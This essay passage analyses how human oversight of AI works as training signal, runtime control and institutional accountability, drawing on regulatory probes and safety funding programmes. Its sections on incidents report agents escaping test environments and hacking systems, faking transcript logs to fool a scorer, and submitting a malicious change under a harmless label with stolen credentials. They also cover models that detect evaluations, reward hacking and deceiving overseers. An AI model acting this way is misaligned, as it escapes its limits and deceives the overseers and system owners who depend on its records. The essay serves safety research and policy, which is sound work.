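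The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also compel answers. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, and it reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios reported that the agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

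On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The AI Act may not cover such cases. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers argue that a research exemption excludes this kind of testing from the law.

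All these actions were at an early stage in December 2026. They show that a forum can make an AI developer answer questions, but they do not yet show that the answers will lead to consequences or safer conduct.

### Why a stronger model changes less here

The non-transfer argument depends on the gap in ability between overseers and the system they oversee. In institutional accountability, the forum oversees a company, and forums have always had to deal with companies that know more than they do. A factory owner in Gujarat knows far more about the plant than the regulator does. Without learning to run a textile factory, the regulator got better information by changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors.

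The same reasoning applies to an AI developer. A manager who would lose a sale by reporting a fault has a reason to play it down, however capable the model is. A court can ask when the manager learned of the fault, and an ordinary email may show it. So findings about incentives, independence and access should stay useful as models improve, even though the 80% reduction in Gujarat does not predict the effect of AI audits.

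The forum may fall behind in other ways. A successful AI company can become much richer than its regulators and use its best models to prepare its defence. A government may also come to depend on the company's products and hesitate to restrict them. These are familiar problems with powerful industries, though AI could make them worse. The non-transfer argument is stronger when accountability depends on judging the AI system itself or on acting before it does something irreversible.

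### Harm that nobody can undo

Punishing a company after a catastrophe doesn't reverse the catastrophe, and the threat of punishment may also be too weak to prevent it. Suppose that a company worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $2 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $20 billion. But the company cannot pay more than it is worth, so the most it can expect to pay is

1% × $100 billion = $1 billion

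A $5 billion precaution that removes the risk would be well worth it for society, but not for the company's shareholders. Lawmakers can bring these interests closer together by requiring insurance or giving a regulator the power to stop the activity in advance.

Preventing an accident requires a different kind of judgement from investigating one, because reviewers have no event to explain, only an argument that the accident will not happen. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, argues that catastrophic harm from irreversible threats inside the company is likely to be mitigated. A reviewer has to decide whether such an argument holds for a model that may be more capable than the reviewer, so the non-transfer argument applies much as it does to a rater judging a difficult proof.

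Forums can act earlier by examining near misses. The damage from the break-in at Hugging Face was repairable, and a court can examine the safeguards involved before a similar failure causes worse damage. This works only if milder failures tend to precede serious ones and companies report the milder ones.

### Evidence that only AI can read

METR's roughly 1,300 transcripts were often many millions of tokens long (tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Even at one million tokens each, they would contain about a billion words, and a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need over 30 years to finish them.

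METR therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The agents were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. One described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a harmless label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR had used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for the analysis and could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled the investigators.

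The agents under investigation had also tampered with the evidence. They found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran, and about 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes. All the fakes METR found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. But METR acknowledges that better tampering might have left no visible trace. Manheim and Homewood point out that log audits work only if the auditor can tell from the logs what happened.

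Some protections don't depend on understanding the agents. A regulator can require developers to keep logs where agents can't reach them, and an inspector can test whether an agent with ordinary permissions can change them. Investigators can have models from different developers read the same records, and can insert events into those records to see which models find them. These measures would not guarantee that investigators notice a very subtle plan, so the more an investigation depends on what the agents intended, the less certain its conclusions will be.

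### Models that suspect a test

Auditors who test a model want to know how it behaves when it is not being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This makes a good result harder to interpret, although a model can consider the possibility without believing it or behaving differently because of it.

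Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of situations it takes for tests and 10% of those it takes to be real. If it suspects 96% of tests, the testers will measure

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% ≈ 1.4%

If it suspects a test in only a tenth of its real work, the rate there will be

0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.1%

(These rates are invented.) Running more tests of the same kind would only make the auditors more confident in the wrong figure.

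Models can also make the opposite mistake. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet, and the models discounted the evidence that their surroundings were real.

Auditors can rely less on staged tests and more on records of ordinary use, much as measurements on the road exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating. This works less well for a model not yet in use, or for rare behaviour whose first real case would be a disaster. A forum can still ask what the company knew about the problem. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that its models may be aware of being evaluated more often than the company believes. An executive who released a model based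 on its test results could reasonably be required to explain how much weight that limitation received.

### Review that cannot keep pace

METR's November review covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, sixteen weeks earlier. If the models were improving at twice their earlier rate, then by the time the public could read the review, they had made as much progress as would previously have taken about 32 weeks. A lawsuit may take years. The findings of a review or lawsuit can still be right about the company's past conduct, but they may come too late to affect the models people are using.

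Continuous access would shorten the delay. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, a proposal from October 2026, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to having outside auditors work inside their companies. The proposal would use such auditors to find out whether a developer's staff understand the research that AI does for them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. The proposal's analysis of leading open-source AI projects found that people made fewer review comments per line as the amount of code grew.

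The auditors would choose and study a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They would then question the people responsible, who would have to explain the work without an AI assistant, like students defending a thesis. At least one person would have to be able to explain each important aspect of the work. Nobody would have to explain a model's behaviour more deeply than the field as a whole can. The auditors would look for evidence that people understood the work when they approved it, not just that they studied it before the meeting.

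If a team failed the audit, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the team fixed the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's right to release anything and force it to withdraw affected releases. These consequences would make the audit a form of accountability in Bovens's sense, provided the company could not simply overrule the auditors.

The auditors would not need to examine everything. If a share *f* of a company's projects would fail and the auditors choose *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

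1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Seventeen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if the failure rate is 25%, but only a 58% chance if the rate is 5%. At the lower rate, it takes 90 audits to reach 99%. The formula assumes that failures are independent. It is better suited to detecting a widespread loss of understanding than to finding one dangerous project.

The proposal gives no results from a trial at an AI company. It does cite some evidence for the incentive behind it, from experiments in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked an automated system's work more carefully. The proposal is more exposed to the non-transfer argument than the other tools, because the auditors have to understand the research too. If AI research becomes too hard for anyone to follow, an honest auditor would have to fail all of it. That would be safe if the company stopped, but competition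 from companies that didn't stop would press the company to lower the standard.

### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human operator can similarly take the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

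A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. Uber's self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while the safety driver was looking away from the road. The NTSB found that the driver's inattention was the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for inadequate risk assessment and for doing too little about safety drivers' tendency to become complacent. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while the self-driving system was in control. The driver had some power to prevent the death, but Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

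The same thing could happen to an engineer who approves an agent's destructive command. The company can point to the approval as proof that a human was in control. An investigator can use research on runtime control to test that claim, by asking whether a careful person in that job could have noticed the danger, understood it, refused and acted in time. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved about 86% of clearly dangerous commands, so one such approval is weak evidence that an engineer was unusually careless. It is better evidence against the company if it knew how often people miss such commands and relied on their approval anyway.

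Courts can use studies of today's users even if the findings do not apply to later systems, because they need to know what a person could reasonably have done with the system in use at the time. An engineer who switched off a warning or ignored a colleague's objection should still bear some responsibility, because the design of the job does not excuse that choice.

Blaming the wrong person also makes the next investigation harder, because employees who expect to be blamed will tell investigators less. The comprehension audit proposal tries to avoid this by applying the consequences of a failed audit to the unit's releases. A failed audit should not lead to disciplinary action or count against anyone in a performance review.

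## What the distinction changes for research funding

A study of people overseeing AI can easily take a year or two to fund, run and publish, and by then developers have released new models. Anyone paying for it has to guess how long the findings will stay useful, and a sensible guess depends on which role the people in the study perform. Five recent funding programmes invite at least some research of this kind:

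- The Alignment Project, which AISI launched with partners in July 2025, funds research on alignment and control. Its research agenda has a part on cognitive science.
- AISI's earlier Systemic Safety Grants paid for work on the institutions and infrastructure around AI.
- Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, ran a 2026 programme on trustworthy AI.
- The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit, closed a call on coordination and accountability in October 2026.
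- Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, ran a call for technical safety research in 2025.

### What the funders invite

Three of the five concern research on the training signal. AISI asks how to limit systematic error among raters, and tells applicants to assume that the model knows more about the task than its raters or any AI assistants helping them. These assumptions build part of the non-transfer argument into the experiment. Under them, AISI asks whether giving raters more time to reflect improves training enough to make up for the smaller number of ratings. It also asks whether people who are allowed to question the stronger model choose questions that would reveal whether its answers are right.

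AISI also invites researchers to test scalable oversight methods with human participants where AI systems cannot yet perform them. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language, and they proposed cross-examination as a remedy. AISI would like someone to test whether it helps, but this is hard to do with people. Cross-examination requires asking a debater what they had in mind at an earlier point in the debate. A developer can restore a saved copy of a model from that point and question it, but a person cannot be returned to an earlier state of mind. An experiment with people could therefore make the method look worse than it would be with machines, whereas the usual concern is that such experiments make a method look better.

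Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to its technical call, has a section on models that exploit human raters' mistakes. It favours studies of whether models learn to do this over projects that "simply observe the imperfections in human labels", and it also favours research on how such models behave when nobody is scoring them. This preference fits the non-transfer argument well, since a catalogue of today's mistakes will become outdated sooner than an account of how a model learns to exploit them. A draft of Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* (2021) already listed "techniques for enhancing human feedback" as one of four directions.

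Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* separates oversight as a training signal from oversight as "deployment-time control", which is close to runtime control. Under the first heading, it asks how known human biases affect methods for supervising stronger models, and whether AI judges have similar biases. Under the second, it asks what a weaker overseer can reliably verify about a stronger system, and which tasks are hard to do but easy to check.

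Open Philanthropy also marked control evaluations as one of its favourite topics. In these evaluations, one team builds an arrangement for using AI safely, while another controls the AI and tries to cause harm before the first team shuts it down. Both Open Philanthropy and AISI invite research on human auditing as part of such arrangements.

Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* most directly addresses whether runtime control is worth having. It requests evidence on when human oversight improves or worsens results, and ways to detect "hollow oversight". It also acknowledges that people might keep control even if performance suffers, for example because a decision would otherwise lack legitimacy or because giving up control would be irreversible. A study that compares only error rates would not account for those reasons.

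*Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, the guide to AISI's systemic grants, lists over-reliance and under-reliance on AI as a topic and suggests monitoring how far people depend on chatbots for legal and medical information. Many of these people would be users, not overseers, so the results would be relevant to runtime control only where someone has the job of catching the system's mistakes.

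The systemic grants cover research on institutional accountability, including incident reporting and insurance. Foresight asks for methods that insurers could use to judge how risky an AI developer is, and for ways to give outside assessors information without leaking the developer's secrets. Schmidt Sciences excludes policy and AI governance from its programme. Open Philanthropy's technical call directs policy and governance applicants to a separate governance call, and Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance had a deadline in January 2026. Exclusion from a technical programme therefore mostly affects which team handles the application.

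| Role | Programme and topic | Kind of study | Strength of the non-transfer argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training signal | AISI, systematic error | Experiments on raters who know less than the model | Strong for how often raters are right, weak for their known biases |
| Training signal | AISI, oversight methods tried with people | Debates and similar exercises | Strong for successes, weaker for failures |
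| Training signal | Schmidt Sciences, supervising stronger models | Tests of methods across gaps in ability | Strong where nobody can check the answer |
| Training signal | Open Philanthropy, exploited rater error | Training experiments with human feedback | Strong for the size of the effect, weaker for how it arises |
| Runtime control | AISI, human auditing | Trials with people | Weak for attention, strong for recognising subtle harm |
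| Runtime control | Open Philanthropy, control evaluations | Contests between attackers and defenders | Strong if future systems are better attackers than those in the test |
| Runtime control | Schmidt Sciences, deployment-time control | Tests of what weaker overseers can verify | Weak where a reliable check exists, strong elsewhere |
| Runtime control | Foresight Institute, when human control helps | Comparisons with and without human control | Strong for where the line falls today, weak for methods of finding it |
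| Runtime control | *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, reliance | Field studies of people and organisations | Weak for habits, stronger for error rates |
| Accountability | *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, incidents and insurance | Studies of institutions and markets | Weak |
| Accountability | Foresight Institute, insurance and investigation | Design and testing of assessment methods | Weak, except for catastrophes without precedent |

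Every programme includes work on both sides of the distinction. A funder who rejected everything marked "strong" would lose AISI's work on rater bias along with its work on rater accuracy, because applicants will often study both in the same experiment.

### What the funders have paid for

The projects a funder supports can differ considerably from the range its call allowed. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications to the Alignment Project, of which 101 reached the second stage and 60 received grants. The winning projects come from mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other fields. The announcement describes three of them: an AI system designed to have few goals of its own, an economic theory of incentives for AI, and a more predictable way of training models. None of these is a study of human overseers. The ELLIS Institute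 (2026) won a fourth grant to study whether models can tell when someone is testing them, which is also not research on overseers. Four projects out of 60 are too few to show how much of the money went to research on people.

The systemic grants were smaller. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists 20 awards of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total. *The Alignment Project*, also from UK AISI, reports that the fund of the same name awarded over £27 million in its first round. But the systemic list includes clearer cases of research on the human side of oversight. Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham received a grant to develop ways to investigate and learn from AI safety incidents, which serves accountability. Judging by its title, a project called Clinical LLM Integration and Oversight probably serves runtime control, and the institute says some of the money supports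 research on how automation affects operators' skills. Other grants on the list, such as one on confidential computing, have little to do with human oversight.

Less is known about the other programmes. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) describes a plan to spend roughly $40 million over five months, but across 21 research areas. Schmidt Sciences offered grants of up to $5 million and was due to tell applicants its decisions in summer 2026. Foresight expects to take about three months to review applications after its October deadline, so its decisions will probably come in early 2027.

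No funder appears to be on record as refusing research on human users because the findings would not transfer to superhuman systems, but this is weak evidence that it never happens. Both AISI programmes rejected more than nine in ten applicants, and Foresight tells applicants that it cannot give individual feedback to those it rejects. A reviewer could easily mark down a study of permission prompts over doubts about transfer without anyone outside the panel knowing.

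The preferences published in these funding calls differ, and they do not show a general bias in favour of methods for superhuman systems. Open Philanthropy wanted some research that could scale to superintelligence, but it set a high bar for "new moonshots" aimed at aligning superintelligent systems. For its systemic programme, AISI looked two to five years ahead and was less interested in highly advanced capabilities that might take much longer to arrive.

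### How long a finding has to last

A rough calculation shows why the role should affect the decision. Suppose that a finding has a chance *p* of surviving each new generation of models, and that three generations pass between the experiment and its publication. The number of generations for which the finding can be expected to hold, counting from the one in use at publication, is

*p*³ + *p*⁴ + *p*⁵ + … = *p*³ / (1 − *p*)

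Suppose a finding about how people's attention declines has a 90% chance of surviving each generation. It can be expected to hold for 0.729 / 0.1, or about seven generations, after publication. If a finding about how often raters spot faults in code has a 50% chance, it can be expected to hold for 0.125 / 0.5, or a quarter of a generation, and would most likely be out of date by the time it was published. (Both percentages are invented, and in reality the chance would change over time.)

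Research on raters may still be worth funding despite this calculation. If the same team could publish within one model generation, the expected life of its finding would rise from a quarter of a generation to a full one. A team could also plan to repeat the experiment on each new model, or study why raters miss faults, since the reason may be more likely to hold for later models than the percentage they miss. Grants of one to three years for a single experiment suit studies of attention or incentives better than measurements of accuracy.

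Funders could ask applicants how long their findings should hold. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria for the first stage: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. None directly addresses this question. Funders could reasonably expect applicants to name the role that the people in their study perform, say which result should still hold for a stronger model, and describe what would show that it did not.

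The role of oversight being studied also affects who should fund the research. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also partners. The guidance lets each funder in the coalition score applications by its own criteria. This is a fairly small concern for research on better training signals, which developers also want, but it would be a serious one for research on how to investigate or penalise developers, for the same reason that factories in Gujarat should not choose their own auditors.

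### Arguments that change roles midway

Writers on both sides sometimes use evidence about one role to draw conclusions about another. Open Philanthropy's call gives a mild example. Explaining why it wanted techniques that could scale to superintelligence, it said that capable systems "could subvert RLHF by reward hacking or by deceiving human overseers". The next sentence begins "Similarly" and raises a worry about AI control and oversight protocols. Open Philanthropy supports this second worry separately, saying that systems might collude without anyone noticing or might tell tests apart from real opportunities to do harm. Without those reasons, it would have extended a doubt about raters to everyone who watches an agent at work. The roles differ because a rater's mistake changes how the model behaves everywhere, while an engineer with an approval gate can refuse one command without understanding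 anything else the agent has learned.

UK AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* says that current methods of runtime control do not reliably work beyond the point "where the challenge becomes too great for human auditors", and concludes that alignment work, on the training side, is important. This is reasonable, since the limits of one safeguard are a reason to work on others. Research on the people in control arrangements is still worthwhile, and AISI lists it among its priorities. Alignment work also faces the problem of human judgement. AISI's first item under alignment methods is how to reward good behaviour that people cannot efficiently judge.

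Schmidt Sciences says that runtime schemes must be able to "scale indefinitely as the capability gap grows". This is a sensible requirement for methods meant to control superhuman systems, but applied to all research on runtime control, it would rule out most of what is useful now. A permission prompt that shows whether a deletion is reversible could prevent many accidents over the next two years, even if nobody could rely on it with a far more capable agent.

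Arguments for research on human oversight can also confuse training with runtime control. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris and colleagues write that human judgements matter "at every stage of the modern alignment training pipeline", and they count auditing AI systems and overseeing them at work among those stages. But approving an agent's command is part of training only if the developer trains on the approval. A researcher who wanted money for a better permission prompt could quote the paper to suggest that the work would help align superhuman models. The prompt may well deserve funding, but the reason would be that it prevents accidents with today's agents.

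LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that value alignment is better understood as "a structural question about governance". On this view, people should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve that. A regulator has to answer those questions, and a better training method would not settle them. But a regulator's legitimacy does not help a rater spot a false proof, so this argument gives no reason to stop working on the training signal.

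*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of 94 papers, finds that value alignment researchers often leave people out, and that some decide what counts as aligned without any human input. This is a good reason to ask more people about their values, which is where the non-transfer argument is weakest, but it doesn't support relying on people to judge whether a difficult answer is correct.

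### The case for studying people

Voudouris and colleagues make the fullest case for funding research on human supervisors. They want a programme built around five bottlenecks. Only some of these depend on the gap in ability between people and AI:

- **Biased and context-sensitive judgement.** People will bring their biases to the outputs of stronger models too, though a stronger model may be better at exploiting them.
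- **Plural and contested values.** People disagree about what they want, and a more capable system does not settle the disagreement.
- **Limited attention and throughput.** This gets worse as AI systems produce more, even if their abilities stay the same.
- **Limited counterfactual reasoning.** To judge an action, an overseer often has to imagine what would have happened without it. This probably becomes harder as the actions become more complicated.
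- **Expertise-limited verification.** People cannot check work they do not understand. This bottleneck is the non-transfer argument's own subject.

The non-transfer argument is therefore strong against one of the five, moderately strong against another and fairly weak against the other three. Voudouris and colleagues would presumably agree about verification, since they say the central challenge is keeping human supervision reliable as systems exceed unaided human expertise.

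Voudouris and colleagues add in their workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, that researchers have rarely applied decades of work on biased judgement to the feedback that trains AI. For example, someone choosing between two answers may change their preference when a third, irrelevant one appears. Voudouris and colleagues also ask how using AI changes people's values over time, which a single-session study cannot show. A project on that question would have to start early, because nobody can later record what people valued before they had used AI for years.

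The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional body with over 3,000 members, bases its case on runtime control. HFES's *The AI Danger In the Making* cites a National Academies study which found that people who oversee automation understand the system poorly, lose track of the situation, become biased by the system's suggestions and lose skills. HFES urges Congress to prohibit AI in critical uses such as defence, aviation and healthcare unless it has safeguards that support human oversight and has passed careful tests. Researchers have documented these problems across several generations of technology, which is good evidence that they will recur with the next.

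But HFES combines this with a different argument, that AI is "still not sufficiently intelligent or capable" to perform reliably where lives are at stake. Some of its evidence concerns the chatbots of 2024. HFES would do better to keep the two arguments separate, because the one about AI's capability will weaken as AI improves, and may disappear in some settings, while the one about people will remain. HFES also asks that AI systems be "ultimately accountable to human decision makers", but accountability in Bovens's sense has to fall on the organisation that built or deployed them.

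Psychologists have known since 1948 that attention declines during long periods of monitoring, so another experiment showing the same decline with AI agents may teach very little, even if its result holds for decades. Better proposals would test a remedy or a new setting, such as overseeing AI output in bulk.

### The case for methods built for superhuman systems

People on the other side can point to how few researchers work on the hardest problem. In 2023, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* counted about 300 alignment researchers worldwide and about seven people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team. These figures are old, but the argument does not depend on them. When money and skilled people are scarce, a study that helps for two years competes for them with one that might prevent a catastrophe.

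Open Philanthropy also argues that fundamental research often takes many years, or even decades, to produce usable techniques, so funders cannot wait until superhuman systems arrive. A study of how people use a particular system can only begin once that system exists. This is a good reason to start theoretical work early and leave some studies of interfaces until later. The case for waiting is weaker for questions about human judgement that researchers can study without the future system, such as how raters behave when the model knows more than they do.

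Bowkis and colleagues give the strongest reason to doubt that more human feedback is valuable in itself. On research tasks that people cannot reliably judge, they write, "human approval does not indicate correctness". They conclude that agents must learn by some other means to do such tasks well the first time, and that existing methods such as debate may not be good enough either. If they are right, the money should go to new training methods. But anyone testing such a method has to know which human errors it must withstand. AISI wants tests that model imperfect human judgement instead of relying on human annotation, and those models would still have to be based on good studies of people.

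The two programmes compete for money but depend on each other's results. For the training signal, a funder could reasonably put most of its money into methods for superhuman systems and a smaller share into measuring the human errors that those methods assume. The same split would make little sense for accountability, because nobody has proposed a superhuman method to replace the court or the regulator.

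### When a failure in training defeats the other roles

A sceptic may accept these distinctions and still think they make no difference. If training produces a dangerous superhuman system, an engineer with a stop button will not outwit it, and an investigator who arrives after a catastrophe cannot undo the damage. On this view, the outcome depends on the training signal, the role that fails first, and research on the other two roles is a distraction.

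The objection is right about a system that is already running, hostile and far more capable than its overseers. Treating the three roles as independent barriers against such a system would be a mistake. If each barrier failed 10% of the time independently, all three would fail together only 0.1% of the time. But a system that can mislead its raters may also be able to get harmful actions past an engineer, so the chance that all three fail could be close to 10%.

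People decide whether to train a system and whether to release it, which the objection leaves out. Institutions influence both decisions before anyone has to control the system. The European Commission can restrict a general-purpose model's access to the EU market. In the US, as Foresight describes, the Department of Commerce placed export controls on two models in the summer of 2026, and researchers lost access overnight. An insurer could charge more for a dangerous training run or refuse to cover it. A legislature could require tests before use, as HFES asks Congress to do. Each of these bodies has to get a company to stop, which doesn't require outwitting the system.

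Suppose there is a 10% chance that training produces a dangerous model and an 80% chance that institutions let the company release it, and that every such release ends in disaster. The risk is

10% × 80% = 8%

Suppose, using invented figures, that better institutions cut the chance of releasing a dangerous model from 80% to 40%. The risk would fall from 8% to 4%, the same reduction as halving the chance that training produces a dangerous model. A funder who looked only at training would miss one of these two ways to reduce the risk.

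This answer has limits, and the most important is that harm can come before release. Foresight notes that in the summer of 2026 an unreleased model broke into another company during a test. Suppose that half of all dangerous models do their damage inside the developer or during testing. The risk becomes

10% × (50% + 50% × 80%) = 9%

Cutting the chance of release to 40% now lowers the overall risk only to 7%, while halving the chance of a dangerous model lowers it to 4.5%. Institutions would have to act earlier, by setting conditions on the training run and on how the company uses its models internally.

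Regulators would also have to know when to act. Bowkis and colleagues warn that an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned model before anyone catches the error. A regulator may be unable to find the flaw in that assessment. Its job would be easier if it could refuse deployment whenever the evidence is inadequate, because it can often see that a claim is untested even when it can't tell whether the claim is true. But this rule would hold back some safe models, and companies and governments that feared falling behind would press for exceptions.

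Some decisions cannot be reversed, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Once the weights are public, anyone can run the model, and AISI considers most safeguards not built into it largely infeasible. A regulator that could have prevented the publication cannot recall the copies. No national regulator controls developers in other countries or those that train models in secret.

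The objection is therefore strongest when a dangerous model can do harm before any outside body can refuse it. This gives funders a reason to spend more on training methods that do not depend on people judging what they cannot understand. It also favours accountability research on decisions made before and during training: what evidence a company must show before it starts, who can refuse permission, and how an outsider would find out that training had begun.
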